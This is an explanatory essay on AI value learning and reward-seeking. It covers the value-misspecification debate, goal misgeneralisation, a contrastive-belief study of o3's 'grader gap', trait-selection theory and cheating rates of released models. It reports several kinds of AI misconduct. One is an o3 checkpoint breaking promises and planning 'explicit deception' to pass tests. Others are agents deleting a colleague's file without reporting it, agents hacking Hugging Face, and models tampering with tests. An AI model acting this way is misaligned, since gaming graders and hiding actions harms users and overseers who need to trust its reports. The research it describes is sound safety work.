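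None of this refutes Dwyer or Mikhail on how children acquire morality. The models are trained on far more language than any child hears, which also matters in the debate about grammar, and that text includes law reports and moral philosophy. Values raise a further difficulty because adults wrote the text, and if adults have an innate moral faculty, their writing reflects its judgments. A network could then learn the principle of double effect from millions of written judgments, even if no child could learn it from what parents say.

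### The dispute over understanding values

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, argued for years that human values are complex and that this makes AI dangerous. In one of Yudkowsky's parables, a man whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far away from it, and a genie grants the wish by blowing up the building and hurling her out. Soares warned in *The Value Learning Problem* that a machine will act as programmed, and that what its makers write down may not match what they intend very well.

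*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) argues that GPT-4 should have made these researchers more optimistic. Barnett accepted that they had always expected a superintelligent machine to understand human values, and had thought it would be hard to make one care about them. But he saw a third problem between these two, which was to produce an explicit function that people could use to find out how good any outcome is. A machine that merely understands values might lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 answers when asked, and Barnett judged its answers nearly as good as an average person's. He quoted Soares's 2016 remark that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".

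Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought at any point since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said the complexity of values matters because all of it has to get into the machine's goals, and he compared the help that better prediction gives with this to the help that smoother ball bearings give someone building a perpetual motion machine. Another critic pointed out that anyone can already phone a stranger and ask them to judge an outcome, and nobody thinks this makes AI safer. Barnett's defenders answered that a stranger is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas developers could build a language model into the system it would guide.

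Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, expects it to be much harder to give a machine the right preferences than to give it true beliefs about people. False beliefs lead to bad predictions, and the machine can correct its beliefs when those predictions fail. Wrong preferences need not make its predictions any worse, so nothing comparable corrects them. A commenter objected that training can penalise bad conduct as readily as false statements, if developers include enough examples of it. That is true of conduct the developers see and can judge. The objection is weaker if the machine behaves well for some reason other than having the right preferences, since the penalties would then never apply.

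Soares made a different objection, about the function itself. He doubted that ordinary people can name anything that would stay good if a very powerful machine pursued it as hard as possible, so in his view matching an ordinary person is not enough. The robot that learned to move a spoon behind a patient's head shows the danger on a small scale, because its reward model was accurate until the robot began searching for the highest score. Barnett thinks Soares sets the standard too high. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* offers him some support with a comparison to image classifiers, which make errors no person would make and can still be reliable enough to use. But the essay also calls it extremely dangerous to depend on machines that are smarter than people and have alien drives.

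Much of the disagreement is over what "values" means. Language models already supply much of what people say they value when asked, and Barnett is right that this was once in doubt. But if "values" means what people would endorse after long reflection, much of the evidence does not exist yet. Soares did not expect that a next-generation model trained only on text from before 1990 and asked what superintelligent machines should aim for would suggest pursuing what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. He considered this only a loose test, since it would measure whether a model can produce a new idea about ethics more than whether it has learned what is worth wanting.

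## Tests of whether trained systems serve users or their grader

A model may learn exactly what is worth wanting and still pursue other goals. Developers shape its behavior largely through reinforcement learning, in which its work is scored by a grader, such as a preference model or a program that tests the model's code. As long as the grader gives high scores to whatever users want, a model can score well either by trying to serve users or by trying to satisfy the grader.

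So the rewards don't determine the model's goal, and a million more of the same kind wouldn't either. Improving the model's understanding of human values doesn't help, because the model must understand kindness equally well whether it aims to be kind or to please a grader that rewards kindness.

### A coin at the end of the level

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues used a simple video game to give an early demonstration of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. They rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Running right led to the coin during training, but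 when the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it.

When several goals fit an agent's training, which one it learns depends on its prior, as it did for preference models. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features strongly influenced what the agents pursued.

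Moving the coin around during training corrects an agent that has only learned to run right, because the agent then misses rewards. But a model that seeks the grader's approval will still fetch the coin, because the grader rewards reaching it wherever it is. Seeking approval and doing the intended task lead to different actions only when the grader makes a mistake, such as passing a program that cheats on its tests. The grader's rewards therefore fail to distinguish the two goals except when it makes a mistake, and then they favour seeking approval.

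### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can still test outside normal training whether a model is trying to serve users or please its grader. A model that is trying to please its grader should change its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader change. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call this dependence *reward-seeking*. Their definition covers both models that pursue approval for its own sake and models that use it to get something else.

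The simplest test is to mention the grader's preferences in a prompt. In one such test, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, and a stray block of data suggested that a grader would reward even ones. The model answered 4. But models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test and choose whatever they think the testers want to see. Their written reasoning doesn't reliably show whether they are thinking about a grader either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

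Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the beliefs into the model:

1. They picked a choice with no right answer. Python programmers, for instance, can build a list with a one-line "comprehension" or a longer "for-loop".
2. A language model wrote fictitious news articles, memos and academic papers, about 4,600 for each of two parties. In one set, the grader rewarded comprehensions. In the other, users preferred for-loops.
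3. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and counted how often each used comprehensions.

The measure is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = rate(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − rate(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

If the first copy used comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. If a model simply favored comprehensions, both copies would use them equally often and the gap would be zero. If it served users instead of the grader, the gap would be negative. For most comparisons the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to change in percentage points.

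The early trials used one party at a time, which let a model infer one party's preferences from another's. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership, for example, learned that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started writing comprehensions. Similarly, a model might adopt the grader's taste because it assumes users share it. Giving the two parties opposing preferences solved this problem, because a model can't assume this if it believes users want the opposite. The documents also never described AI models following anyone's preferences, because a model could have imitated that behaviour.

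### The results for o3

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three matters of coding style, six pairings and two directions of preference. The pairings were drawn from the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, for comparison, an invented EU law.

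Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did, regardless of which other party the grader was paired against. Results for pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to any stated preference. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a test about keeping a promise, but smaller and less certain on programming tasks with an ethical dilemma and on longer exercises.

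Using the wrong kind of loop harms nobody, so the researchers repeated the comparison with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't finish its programming task without that tool. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
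|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader cared about finishing roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by nearly 70. The late version had broken its promise about as often before reading the first set of documents, so those documents did not make it dishonest. The second set made it honest, even though it also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

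Ignorance of what the developers wanted does not explain this. In one transcript, which the researchers chose because it was striking, the late version recalled that the leadership treated any lie as a serious failure. It then reasoned that its work was usually scored on whether the tests passed, described its plan as "explicit deception", and carried it out. Language models learn a great deal about morality from text, but in this case that knowledge did not determine what the model did.

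The 9% figure may be more worrying than the 87%. A developer who tested the late version's honesty when it expected a reward for honesty would get a good result but learn little about what it does when it expects a reward for something else.

### How far to trust the measure

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but the copy trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers blame that copy's training, partly because the original model already leaned towards the grader. They may be right, but the result means the test is weakest at detecting a disposition to please users, which is the one developers most want to confirm.

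The evidence of growth over time comes from a single training run, and the tasks were mostly short. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. Reinforcement learning may not have had this effect on Olmo, or the replication may have missed it. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because they had needed many attempts to get the documents and training right.

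### What varied training strengthens

Proofs about inverse reinforcement learning show that watching an agent in a second environment can reveal almost everything about its goal that the first left unclear, and moving the coin does something similar for the game-playing agent. But a recent theory of how traits spread during training gives a reason to doubt that enough variety in training would settle a model's goal.

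Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the pressures in training that make a trait, such as thinking about the grader, more or less common. A separate paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), uses a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, which shows how a trait can spread without anyone meaning to reward it:

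change in T = Cov(ω, s) = E[ωs] − T

Here *s* is 1 for a response that shows the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, *T* is the share of responses that show it, and ω is the factor by which a training step changes a response's probability. Suppose 10% of a model's responses include reasoning about its grader, and a training step makes these responses 1.2 times as likely because they score a little better than the rest. The share then rises to 0.1 × 1.2 = 12%. If they had scored no better or worse than the rest, the covariance would be zero and the share would stay at 10%.

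The framework of van der Weij and colleagues predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. In a made-up example, training lasts for 1,000 rounds, and a strategy becomes 1% stronger in each round where it works. In a single environment, a trick that works only there and a general habit of working out what the grader wants both gain from every round, so the trick keeps any lead it started with. If the rounds are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick gains from only 10 rounds, while the general habit gains from all 1,000. The habit could start with a thousandth of a trick's strength and finish about 19 times as strong as the trick.

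*Physics of RL*, a blog post from March 2026, reached a similar conclusion with a toy model. The less likely a model was to think about reward at the start, the more varied its training had to be for that habit to become dominant, but with enough variety it always did. The o3 results are consistent with this idea but don't test it, because they compare earlier and later stages of one run, not more and less varied training.

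Training on varied tasks does remove habits like running to the right, which work only in some places. But trying to do what users want is also a general strategy, and it gets just as much reward wherever the grader judges well. A commenter on *Physics of RL* noted that arithmetic also carries over between tasks, though it isn't a form of reward-seeking. We should therefore expect general strategies to beat local ones, but we can't tell from this which general strategy will win. Flaws in the grader would favour reward-seeking. A model's habits before reinforcement learning might favour it too, since Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which training strengthens what is already common.

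Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that would all do equally well in training, and calls it far from certain that any of them will arise. One countermeasure is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the behaviour the grader rewards is allowed. A model that exploits a flaw in the grader is then following instructions, so rewarding it no longer trains it away from the goal of doing what its developers want. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial remedy that can still have undesirable effects.

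### Cheating by released models

Released models go through much more training than the versions of o3 in the experiment, often including safety training, and their behavior varies widely. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

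OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. All these models have learned from enormous amounts of human writing, and any of them could probably explain why you shouldn't delete a colleague's files. Differences in moral knowledge therefore probably don't explain this range, and differences in later training are a more plausible cause.

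The figures can't show which part of the training was responsible, because the models differ in base model, size, training tasks, graders and safety training all at once. A cheating rate also doesn't reveal a model's goal. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses the word "cheating" for its own tests without necessarily implying intent to deceive.

Alex Meinke, who worked on both the o3 study and the framework for training dynamics, gives examples of cheating without reward-seeking and of reward-seeking without cheating (*Alex Meinke's Shortform*, 2026). A well-known game-playing agent steered its boat in circles to collect points, although it had no concept of a reward. A chatbot might notice that it could rig the tests on its code, but write the code properly because a grader would probably catch it. Gray Swan's test would count that chatbot as honest. A rate of 0.8%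 is good news for anyone who uses the model on similar tasks, but a model that serves its users and a model that expects to be checked could both produce it.

Meinke believes that most current models seek reward. His evidence includes an incident in which AI agents hacked into the company Hugging Face. He argues that training had surely never rewarded that particular act, so the agents must have done it in pursuit of a high score. But a general habit of finishing the task by any means might also have led them to hack it.

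Isolating a cause would require two copies of one model that differ in a single part of their training. Højmark and colleagues had something close to this. Redwood Research had trained two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks with tests that they could tamper with, and both learned to do so. On the choice between comprehensions and for-loops, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Rewarding a model for cheating can therefore make it follow its grader on matters unrelated to cheating, though the size of the effect seems to depend on the model.
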